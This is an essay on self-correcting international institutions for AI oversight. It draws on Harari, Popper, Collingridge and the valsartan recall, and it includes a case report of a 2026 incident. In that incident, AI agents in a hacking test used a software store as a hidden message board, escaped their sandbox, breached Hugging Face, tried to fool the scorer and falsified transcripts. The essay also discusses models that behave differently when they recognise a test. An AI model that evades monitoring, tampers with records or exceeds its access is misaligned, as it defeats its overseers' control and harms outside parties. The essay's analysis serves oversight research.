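# Self-correcting international institutions for AI development

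## What a self-correcting institution is and why misaligned AI calls for one

A self-correcting institution is one with working procedures for finding its own mistakes and changing its rules in response. Examples include appeal courts, elections and scientific journals. The historian Yuval Noah Harari centred *Nexus* (2024), his history of information networks, on this idea, and argues that artificial intelligence (AI) needs such institutions. So far no international body oversees the most capable AI systems in this way. The question of whether one could do so has become more practical since the book came out, because AI systems have pursued goals that their developers did not intend, notably the agents that breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026.

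### Harari's account

In *Institutions' Role in Governing AI*, a short Big Think video lesson, Harari defines a self-correcting mechanism broadly, as one that lets a person, an animal or an institution identify and correct its own mistakes without relying on something outside to do it. A child learning to walk falls over, gets up and tries something else. Elections let a country correct itself in a similar way. Voters give power to a party, see how its policies turn out, and can decide at the next election that they made a mistake.

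Elections are not enough on their own, though, because voters can only correct a mistake that somebody has been free to discover and publish. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Noema magazine, Harari points to Russia and Venezuela, where leaders who won power through elections now refuse to give it up. A government that controls the courts and the media can keep holding and winning elections.

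The press and science supply some of that. SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a study guide to Harari's book, explains that a newspaper can retract an error the next day. Scientists go further and build their institutions on the assumption that everyone makes errors. In a passage collected in Goodreads' *Nexus Quotes*, Harari argues that even geniuses suffer from confirmation bias, so nobody can trust them to correct their own work, and that scientific institutions therefore reward members who try to disprove accepted theories.

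Harari also applies the idea to an institution's own rules. He contrasts the US Constitution, whose Article V sets out how to amend it, with the Bible, which has no such procedure because believers take it to be the word of God. The standard example is slavery, which the original Constitution condoned and a later amendment banned, but that amendment came in 1865, 76 years after the Constitution took effect and at the end of a civil war. An amendment procedure is much less useful when the people who benefit from a mistake can block its use.

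Harari's most important claim for AI is that "as a network becomes more powerful, its self-correcting mechanisms become more vital" (quoted in Tom Johnson's *Review of Yuval Noah Harari's "Nexus"*, 2025). This is because a more powerful network does more damage with each mistake it leaves uncorrected. But needing these mechanisms does not guarantee that a network will have them.

Self-correction also has drawbacks. Wink (2025), in notes on the book, records Harari's view that every network has to balance truth against order, and that scientific journals do not maintain public order. Wink also notes the case of Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics and kept his position for years with Stalin's support, while his critic Nikolai Vavilov lost his life. Soviet biologists knew how to find the error but had no way to make the state act on it.

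Johnson, who writes software documentation, thinks Harari overlooks how much the industry already corrects its mistakes. Software companies release often and respond to complaints. When users disliked the colder tone of OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, the company brought back some of the warmth in version 5.1. This is a fair point about faults that customers notice and dislike, but it is much less reassuring about faults that customers never see, or that suit the customer and hurt someone else.

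### The correction loop

Correction can be divided into five steps, which together make up the correction loop. Someone has to detect the error, diagnose its cause, decide on a remedy, enforce it, and check that it worked. A drug recall goes through all five, and the 2018 recall of valsartan, a common blood pressure medicine, is well documented.

In mid-2018, European regulators learned that some valsartan contained N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), a probable human carcinogen. The active ingredient came from Zhejiang Huahai, a manufacturer in China.

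Finding the cause took longer. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visited the factory in July and August. The contamination may have begun in November 2011, when the company approved a change to its manufacturing process to raise yield and cut costs, according to PharmaCompass' *Valsartan may have been contaminated since 2011, says FDA warning letter* (2018). According to a timeline kept by the consumer site Drugwatch, the FDA then found contaminated valsartan from an Indian company with a similar process. This suggested that the chemistry was at fault, not just one careless factory. European regulators finished identifying the sources of the contamination in April 2019, according to Debrecen Sun's *European regulators make recommendations drawing on lessons learnt from presence of nitrosamines* (2020), which carries an official release.

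The regulators did not wait for that before deciding what to do. Brennan (2018) reported in *Following EU Recalls, FDA Announces Voluntary Recall of Drugs Containing Valsartan* that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) initiated recalls in early July 2018, pending a review, and that the US recall followed within two weeks. Regulators also have to decide how far a recall should reach. FDA's *Drug recall information for consumers, health care professionals and industry* sets out three classes. Class I covers drugs with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm, and the recall generally extends to patients. A class III recall, for something like a minor labelling error, generally stops at the wholesaler. The agency limits the reach of recalls because patients who suddenly lose a medicine can also come to harm.

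The FDA could do more than persuade manufacturers to comply. On 28 September 2018 it placed Zhejiang Huahai on an import alert, which barred the company's drugs from the United States.

The last step is to check that the correction worked. The FDA reviews whether a company notified its customers and removed the product, and takes further action if the recall fell short. A broader check is whether the underlying problem has gone away, and in this case it had not. By April 2019 a related impurity had turned up in a few batches of pioglitazone, a diabetes medicine, and the loop started again that September, when the EMA began a review of ranitidine, a heartburn medicine.

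The correction lag is the time from the start of an error until a remedy is in force. It consists of the time to detect the error and the time to respond. If the contamination began in November 2011, detection took more than six and a half years, and the first recalls followed within weeks. New manufacturing requirements took roughly nine months more. A better test of the ingredient in 2012 could have saved years, while a faster recall procedure would have saved almost no time.

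### Three things that may need correcting

Regulators corrected three different things in the valsartan affair. The recall dealt with the tablets, and an FDA warning letter dealt with the company. RAPS's *FDA Warns China’s Zhejiang Huahai Over Failures to Detect Impurities in Valsartan* reports that the company had failed to investigate the impurities and then sent the FDA an inadequate reply. European regulators also reviewed their own practices. GMP-Verlag's *EMA* summarises the plan the EMA published in October 2020, which gives each of its 40 recommendations a lead body and a time frame. Only this review is self-correction in the strict sense, because the recall and the warning letter were one organisation correcting another.

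Correction in AI has the same three parts. An AI system may need correcting, and its developer can retrain, restrict or withdraw it. The developer's conduct may need correcting, for example if it skipped a safety test or withheld a bad result. The overseeing institution may also have to fix its own rules, perhaps because a test it relies on no longer measures anything useful.

A body can manage one of these and fail at another. *FDA Spotted Quality Defects at Valsartan Manufacturer Almost Two Years Before Recall* (Brennan, 2018) reports that FDA inspectors recorded quality defects at the Zhejiang Huahai factory in November 2016 and again in May 2017. The inspectors were finding problems with the company's conduct, but contaminated valsartan stayed on the market for another year. The reverse could happen with AI if a regulator made a company withdraw one model and the company trained the next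 one in the same way. A regulator could also handle both models and companies competently while applying rules that went out of date two years earlier.

### What misaligned AI adds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Many agents consist of a frontier model and software that gives it access to the tools.

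An AI system is misaligned when it pursues a goal that conflicts with the intentions or limits set by those responsible for it. In Harari's main example, social media companies told their algorithms to increase user engagement, and the algorithms did so by spreading outrage, which nobody had told them to do. Johnson objects that it is unclear how far human choices shaped those algorithms. Robinson, in *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, retells a case that involves a language model. In a test, GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. It turned to a worker on TaskRabbit, and when the worker asked whether it was a robot, it said no and claimed to have a visual impairment. The testers had set the goal but had not told GPT-4 to lie. Whether this counts as misalignment depends on whether honesty was among the limits they had set, and real cases are often unclear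 in the same way.

Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Misalignment need not lead to it, since people can retrain or switch off a misaligned system if they notice in time. Harari accepts that a company could shut down a single malfunctioning model. He sees a harder problem if hospitals, schools and armies all come to depend on huge numbers of AI systems before anyone discovers the mistake, because nobody can shut down every hospital to correct it.

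An AI agent with a goal of its own might weaken both detection and enforcement in the correction loop. It might behave well during a test and differently afterwards, whereas a drug tablet has the same contents whether or not an inspector is looking at it. The AI might also evade an attempt to stop it.

Harari favors institutions over a fixed set of rules because nobody can foresee how AI will develop over the next few decades, so nobody can write all the necessary rules in advance. In Big Think's lesson, he calls for "living institutions" with excellent staff and access to the best technology. In the Noema interview, he goes further and claims that a system whose every action people could anticipate would not be AI at all, which looks more like a definition than an argument. Fixed rules can also do some good without perfect foresight. For example, a legislature can require companies to report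 serious incidents without knowing what the incidents will be. But the weaker claim that rule-writers will fail to anticipate some failures seems hard to deny, and it is enough to justify a procedure for revising the rules.

### Why national rules may not be enough

A national regulator could run the whole loop within its own borders. There are three reasons to doubt that this would suffice.

First, a few countries do most AI development. Harari told Bruce Edwards of *Finance & Development*, the International Monetary Fund's magazine, that most countries are very far behind, and compared this with the nineteenth century, when a handful of industrial powers came to dominate the rest of the world. However, if two or three governments have jurisdiction over nearly all frontier developers, good national laws there would cover most of the problem. But everyone else would have to hope that those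 governments act, and would have little say in how.

Second, harm from AI crosses borders. The valsartan crossed borders too, but the FDA could stop the drug at the border, and Zhejiang Huahai had a commercial reason to let American inspectors into its factory. An AI model does not pass through customs, since people can reach it over the internet or download a copy, and an agent running in one country can break into computers in another. A government can still block a service or fine a company that does business locally, but these powers give a small country very little leverage over a foreign developer.

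The third reason is competition. Suppose two developers would both prefer that each spend an extra six months on safety testing. Neither wants to do it alone and fall behind, so both may skip it. Governments face the same temptation when they consider rules that would slow their own companies. A binding agreement could in principle solve this if each side can tell whether the other is keeping to it, but the same rivalry makes an agreement harder to reach. Harari expects that joint action on AI would be very difficult in a world split into competing blocs, as in the Cold War.

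### Kinds of transnational body

A transnational body is an organisation whose authority or membership crosses national borders. The phrase "an international body for AI" covers several options, which differ a good deal in how they would correct mistakes.

A treaty is a binding agreement between states, not an organisation. A treaty with no staff depends on its members to notice problems. To change a treaty's text, the members usually have to negotiate again and often have to ratify the result at home, which can take years.

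States can also set up a treaty organisation with its own permanent staff, budget and procedures. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, is the best-known model in debates about AI. Its staff can look for errors continuously, but only within the powers member states have granted.

In a network of regulators, national officials share information and coordinate their rules, while each country keeps its legal authority. *FDA Takes Steps to Address Root Causes of Sartan Safety Issues* (Mulero, 2019) describes how the FDA worked this way with the EMA and other regulators on the causes of the valsartan problem. A network can move quickly because it needs no new treaty. But it can only be as strong as its members' domestic powers, and a country without a capable regulator can contribute little.

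An industry body is an association of companies, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which several leading AI developers founded in 2023. The members of such a body know the technology best and can change their standards in weeks. But they also fund the body and can leave it, so it would struggle to punish them.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Nobody has yet run a self-correcting international institution for frontier AI, so there is no direct test of whether one would work. The available evidence is of several kinds, and they do not all deserve the same weight.

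Theory can identify the conditions under which an institution learns from its errors, but it cannot establish that AI meets them. A case report, which is a detailed account of one incident, can prove that something is possible. For example, the valsartan case proves that a contaminant can go unnoticed in a regulated industry for years, though it doesn't show how often this happens.

Historical cases from nuclear energy, aviation and other dangerous technologies cover whole institutions over decades, including their failures. They are hard to compare with AI, though, because uranium is scarcer and easier to detect than software. Statistical studies compare many treaties, so they depend less on which examples are chosen. But governments tend to sign treaties they already intended to obey, which can make a treaty look more effective than it was.

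Studying existing AI bodies avoids the need for analogies with other fields, but their record covers only a few years. Design studies and proposals describe what people could build, but they are not evidence that it would work. Technical tests can show whether inspectors could detect a breach of an AI agreement if governments gave them access. They can't show whether governments would give that access, which is a political question.

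## Theory: when learning from error works and when it cannot

### The case for trial and error

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, made the best-known argument for governing by trial and error in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He called his method piecemeal social engineering. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, a government using it picks a concrete problem such as unemployment, changes one institution at a time, watches the effects and adjusts. Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy* quotes Popper's description of the reformer as "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved".

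Popper wanted small steps because they produce better evidence. If a government overhauls its taxes, schools and courts all at once and crime then rises, nobody can tell which change was responsible. He also thought that sweeping plans require concentrated power, and that rulers with that much power tend to silence the critics who could tell them what is going wrong.

Popper, however, gives designers of AI institutions no rule for how big a step is too big. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, points out that Popper set no limit on the scope of a piecemeal reform. In the end Popper distinguished piecemeal from utopian reform by the reformer's attitude. A piecemeal reformer keeps an open mind about how far to go, while a utopian has decided in advance to rebuild everything. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper at first counted the early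 Soviet experiments as piecemeal.

In *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959), the American political scientist Charles Lindblom describes two ways an official could deal with inflation. The official could rank every value at stake, list every possible policy, from strict central control to a completely free market, and work out which is best. Or the official could try to keep prices level, with perhaps one or two other goals in mind, and compare a few options. Lindblom thought the first method practicable only for very simple problems. The second works because policymaking never stops, so later decisions can repair earlier ones. Genus and Stirling note in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that it also relies on the people a policy affects, whose objections help to prevent the worst mistakes of central planning. A country with no voice in an international body cannot raise such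 objections there.

Aaron Wildavsky, another American political scientist, applied the argument to dangerous technology. He wrote a letter to *American Scientist* days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979) attacks the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee against mistakes. Possible harms are endless, so guarding against all of them uses up the resources people will need when something unforeseen happens. Fewer trials also leave more errors undiscovered.

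Wildavsky called the two approaches anticipation, which means preventing harm, and resilience, which means recovering from it. He wanted a balance, with precautions against only the most likely or most dangerous harms. In his later book, *Searching for Safety*, he also accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he thought resilience was usually better. He is therefore less opposed to AI precautions than he might seem, and the dispute is about which AI risks are large enough to justify them. He said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry, because a society with several sources of energy can cope if one fails. The same reasoning would count against relying on one or two AI models for everything.

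These arguments depend on three conditions. Errors have to be visible, so that people can trace them to a cause, small enough that society can recover, and reversible, so that later decisions can repair them.

Pesticides in the United States met these conditions only in part. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) describes how beekeepers noticed their bees dying soon after farmers began using inorganic pesticides in the 1870s. Entomologists put netting over a tree with bees inside, sprayed it as usual, and found that most of the bees died. By the 1890s farm advisers were telling growers to wait to spray until the trees had finished blossoming, and orchardists quickly did so.

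Learning from error worked much less well for DDT, because persuasive evidence of harm took about 25 years to accumulate. Arsenic from earlier pesticides had also built up in some orchard soils to more than forty times its natural level, and no policy change could quickly undo that. Morone and Woodhouse still conclude that slow feedback delayed learning but did not prevent it, and that most Americans in the 1980s were safer from pesticides than a generation or two earlier. But they attribute this partly to an ecosystem that had been "more forgiving than reasonably might be expected", which policymakers cannot rely on.

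### Errors that come too late or too large

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a more general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. Cars were one of his examples. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used them, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution they would cause.

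Technologies become harder to control later partly because groups with an interest in keeping them form and obstruct controls, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*. But the dilemma is worse for some technologies than for others. The same article reports that regulators have tended to do better where people understood how a technology causes harm, even if the technology was new. In the valsartan recall, for example, chemists could work out how the impurity formed. Regulators are less likely to have this advantage with misaligned AI, because developers often cannot say why a model acquired a particular goal.

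Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect his remedies. He recommended keeping several technical options open and choosing those with a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be wrong. He distrusted technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI, with its enormous data centres, has most of these features. Developers still have some choice over control cost. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot recall the copies.

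The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable, even with good management, in systems that combine interactive complexity and tight coupling. In interactively complex systems, parts affect each other in ways the operators do not expect. In tightly coupled ones, one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Engineers can calculate how often a single part fails and install a spare. But *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* notes that when parts are closely coupled, failure may become more likely in ways that nobody knows.

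Large groups of AI agents acting on each other's output seem to be both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow's critics reply that some organisations, such as air traffic control, run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. His theory is therefore a better guide to where accidents are likely than to whether they are inevitable.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn balls that are beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, nuclear weapons could have been a black ball if they had been easy to make from common materials. Bostrom hypothesises that continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at preventive policing and global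 governance.

Past survival is weak evidence against Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, since nobody would be around to record the failure. But the hypothesis gives no particular reason to think that AI is a "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom's possible remedies, which include very intrusive surveillance and much stronger global governance, also worry people who think like Popper. Bostrom accepts that these could help a despot. An institution strong enough to stop every catastrophic experiment might be extremely hard to remove if it turned out to be a mistake.

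### Whether near misses can fill the gap

A defender of trial and error can reply that nobody has to wait for a catastrophe, because people can learn much the same lessons from near misses. Morone and Woodhouse report, for example, that the accident at Three Mile Island exposed faults in management, maintenance, operation and design. Yet the average radiation dose it gave people living within fifty miles was less than 1 per cent of what they get from background radiation in a normal year.

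Near misses only help if people treat them as warnings. Engineers found damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights before a seal failed and destroyed *Challenger* in 1986. Those flights had landed safely, so managers came to regard the damage as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and Lodge (2009) mentions it as one way organisations cause crises.

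A near miss also has to resemble the disaster for investigators to learn from it. A small leak at a reactor involves many of the same valves and procedures as a large one. But if an AI agent tries and fails to escape its developer's control, investigators may learn little about a more capable successor that would use a different method. An institution can require companies to report near misses, which takes little effort and is probably worthwhile, but it cannot ensure that the near misses are informative.

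An institution can also produce small errors on purpose. Morone and Woodhouse found that American regulators did this by testing, instead of just waiting to learn from experience. The regulators also built in protections to limit the damage, sometimes assumed the worst, and set priorities among risks. These methods make trial and error possible for technologies that would otherwise be too dangerous for it, provided the tests are realistic.

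### The cost of delay

Correction also has to be quick enough. Suppose AI capability doubles every *d* months and an institution corrects an error *T* months after it begins. Capability grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over that period. If *d* is 6, systems become twice as capable during a six-month lag and 4,096 times as capable during a six-year lag, which allows twelve doublings.

These numbers are only illustrative, and they depend heavily on the doubling time. If the doubling time is one year, the six-year correction gives a factor of 64.

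Under the formula, halving the longer delay reduces growth more than halving the shorter one. Suppose detection takes 66 months and the response takes six. Halving the response time removes half a doubling, which reduces the growth by about 30 per cent. Halving the detection time removes five and a half doublings, which reduces it by a factor of about 45. An institution with good monitoring but a slow treaty procedure would gain more from speeding up its response.

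The model leaves out a lot. Capability has no natural unit, and a system that scores twice as high on some measure may not be twice as dangerous. Danger might barely change for years and then jump when systems acquire one particular skill. Growth might speed up or slow down. A regulator can also take provisional measures before it finishes its diagnosis, as European regulators did with valsartan.

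Overseers may also get better, perhaps by using AI themselves. If their ability doubles every 12 months while AI capability doubles every six, the gap grows by a factor of 64 over six years, compared with 4,096 if overseers do not improve. If both double at the same rate, the gap does not grow. The argument from delay therefore depends on how fast AI improves relative to oversight, and it is weaker if advances in AI also improve oversight.

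### When it pays to comply

A quick and well-judged correction achieves nothing if governments ignore it. Suppose a government has agreed to limit AI training and is considering whether to cheat. It gains *G* if it cheats undetected and loses *L* if caught, and the probability of detection is *p*. On average, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, while complying is worth zero. Complying is therefore the better choice when *p* exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *G* is 10 and *L* is 40, the threshold is 0.2, so inspectors need to catch more than one breach in five.

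A government might value a lead in AI much more highly than in the first example. If *G* is 100 and *L* is still 40, the threshold rises to about 0.71. The formula assumes that a government loses its gain when it is caught, but it might keep the model it trained illegally. Complying is then the better choice only when *p* exceeds *G/L*. That ratio is 0.25 in the first example and 2.5 in the second, where even certain detection would not be enough.

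A court can impose the loss within a country, but no court can reliably impose it on a powerful state. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argued that treaties between sovereign states must therefore enforce themselves. No country should be able to gain by leaving or breaking the treaty, given how the others would respond. The others must also be willing to follow through, because a threat that would hurt the punishers more than it helped them is not credible.

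A simple version of his model shows how demanding this is. Suppose each of 100 countries can adopt a safety measure that costs it 10 and gives all 100 countries a benefit of 4 each. If all adopted it, each would gain a net 390. But no country would adopt it alone, and two countries would each get only 8 for a cost of 10. Three is the smallest group worth forming, since each member gets 12. If one of the three leaves, the other two drop the measure as well, so nobody wants to leave. A fourth member would net 6 by staying but 12 by leaving, because the other three would continue without it, so the stable treaty has only three members out of 100.

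Treaties can do better by changing the payoffs, for instance by restricting trade with countries that stay out. Agreement is also easier for AI because only a few countries do most of the development. Suppose there are just two, and each gains 6 for every country that adopts the measure and gives up 10 if it adopts, as before. If both adopt it, each comes out ahead by 2. If either leaves, the other stops too and both get nothing, so neither gains by leaving. But this works only if each can see what the other is doing.

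### When the system distorts the evidence

In the cases discussed so far, the error signal, the information an overseer uses to learn that something has gone wrong, may have been late or faint, but what was being overseen did not interfere with it. People have interfered with such signals before. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during the test. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Genus and Stirling mention a subtler case from the 1930s, when the findings of one dominant expert on lead resulted in an erroneous limit for safe exposure.

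Misaligned AI can cause the distortion itself, without anyone at the company deciding to cheat. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. He contrasts them with COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Outsiders cannot examine COMPAS because its methods are a trade secret. A court or legislature could fix that by ordering disclosure, but disclosure does not solve the problem with frontier models, even if the overseer gets the weights and training logs.

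More testing may not solve it either. If a model breaks its rules in 5 per cent of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will observe a failure rate of about 0.5 per cent. Running ten times as many tests will make their estimate more precise but no closer to 5 per cent. Correction can even make things worse. If the developer retrains the model until it passes, the retraining may remove the bad behaviour or just make the model better at recognising tests, and the test results will look the same in both cases.

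A distorted signal also affects the earlier calculations, because it lengthens the time to detection and lowers the chance of catching a government or company whose systems break the rules. It makes near misses much less useful too, since a system that hides its failures will also hide the small ones.

Rost compared six ways of governing AI and found that the quality of an institution's design affected its ability to correct or halt a system more than it affected some other qualities, such as its ability to justify decisions to the public. He rated all six himself, and he says that his sample cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions. Still, the idea is plausible, since an overseer can cut off a system's access to computers without understanding its reasoning. The overseer needs a reason to act, preferably one that does not depend on the system's cooperation.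 Measurements of ordinary use can help, as they did with Volkswagen. Activity logs can also help if they are stored where the agent cannot change them. This precaution matters because altered records were part of the Hugging Face breach in 2026.

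## Case report: the AI agents that breached Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers without being told to. Both companies published dated accounts and outside investigators read the agents' records, so we can follow the incident through each step of the correction loop, sometimes to the minute.

### The test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to capture a "flag", hidden data that proves the attack worked. According to the technical report it published on 26 August, OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, an internal store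 of software packages.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, there are 198 that no model has ever solved. This mattered because OpenAI had trained the main model involved, a research prototype it never meant to release, to be very persistent. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

### From a note in May to a breach in July

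The problem began during training, two months before the breach. On 12 May an agent that could not find a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note the next day and added their own, and Artifactory became an unofficial message board. By 26 May agents had used it to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access.

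On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to communicate, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. Responders investigating on 5 July found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it overnight and allowed cyber tests to resume on 7 July. Agents had internet access again less than two days after the rebuild.

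The agents got past the restrictions by exploiting unknown flaws in shared software and using login credentials that people had left exposed online. On 11 July they extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers. Later that day they ran their own commands there, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access across several computing clusters. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

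Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then the company had worked out that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose it was, and had reported the attack to law enforcement. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that they could run on their own computers.

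OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about agents attacking its own systems, and about five and a half hours later its responders began shutting down the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, contacted Hugging Face again, and established that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July but did not stop all training and use of the research model until 25 July.

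OpenAI's first public account (OpenAI, 2026) credits its security team with discovering the activity internally. That is true of the 19 July alert, which concerned OpenAI's own network. But Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently did not know about the outside breach until Hugging Face disclosed it.

### Where the time went

The dates give a separate correction lag for each error.

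| Error | Began | Noticed | Remedy | Time to detect | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet through Artifactory | 26 May | About 26 May | 20 July, when OpenAI cut off access to Artifactory | About 0 days | 55 days |
| Agents gain administrator control of Artifactory | 26 June | 5 July | 5 July, though agents were back online by 8 July | 9 days | Same day |
| Breach of Hugging Face, as Hugging Face handled it | 11 July | By 13 July | 13 July | 2 days at most | 2 days at most |
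| Breach of Hugging Face, as OpenAI handled it | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days | Same day |

OpenAI's problem was nearly the opposite of the one in the valsartan case, where detection was slow and the response was quick. OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs early, but the people who saw the message board did not stop it, so better monitoring in May would have helped very little. OpenAI acknowledges that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication. The 5 July repair also failed at the last step of the loop, because responders fixed the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests before establishing whether the agents would just look for others.

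A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, and a company that stopped a test at every alert would learn little from testing. This gives the staff on call a reasonable excuse for 27 June, but a much weaker one for 5 July, when responders had found an unauthorised user with lasting access.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate in hindsight, about a system designed with this incident in mind. The rule about pausing is probably the more important change, because OpenAI's staff had already received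 alerts and carried on.

The public waited longer. People learned of the breach five days after it began, of OpenAI's role after ten days, and of the May and June warnings in full after 46 days. The message board had existed for 70 days when OpenAI made its first disclosure.

### What the outside investigators found

At OpenAI's invitation, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour, working with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files to the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents assigned work to others, and some risked their own chances of passing by running experiments to get information for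 the group.

METR also disagrees with OpenAI about why the agents attacked. OpenAI said in July that they were looking for test solutions. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the flag for any task. But they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check. If METR is right about the motive, hiding the answers better would not have removed it.

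METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record in at least 96 of the about 1,300 transcripts it examined, or roughly 7 per cent. The agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases METR found were small and obvious trials, and the agents wrote in their reasoning about tricking the scorer, not people. METR cannot rule out that it missed subtler falsification. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless the monitors read a different record from the one METR received. An inspector from an international body would face the same difficulty, and would need to know which records the agents could reach.

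METR's audit has other limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could cover, agreed the questions with METR in advance, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had joined the attack, to read the transcripts. METR also admits that when it made judgement calls in drafting the report, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. An inspector with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about that. METR's remit excluded OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies, so the audit does not show whether the correction worked.

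### The UN panel's brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* on 21 September. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions that could together lead to loss of control: an AI system has a misaligned goal, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings leave it free to do so. He said all three had come together in a real system.

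They are evidently not sufficient for a lasting loss of control, since people stopped the agents. But the panel concludes that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones, which might be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do. The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it does not treat that uncertainty as reassuring. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity but makes no recommendations.

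The panel identifies neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but it worries more that current training methods can give agents their own goals and lead them to knowingly break safety rules and hide it. OpenAI's review of its training records supports much of this. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the underlying system to change the time, and training rewarded it for doing so. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. It is less clear whether the agents had goals of their own, because they were pursuing the high scores that training had rewarded.

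### Misaligned model or negligent company

Two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) rejected the panel's approach in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, arguing that the system did exactly what OpenAI had built it to do. They argue that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces its rules weakly. They think that describing agents as cheating or sacrificing themselves shifts blame from the company to the model, and that the agents' written reasoning is only plausible text and should not be read as evidence of intentions. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* made a similar complaint about the panel's earlier work. Tucker and colleagues want governments to rely on liability for corporate misbehaviour, which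 they consider sufficient grounds for action without contested claims about catastrophe.

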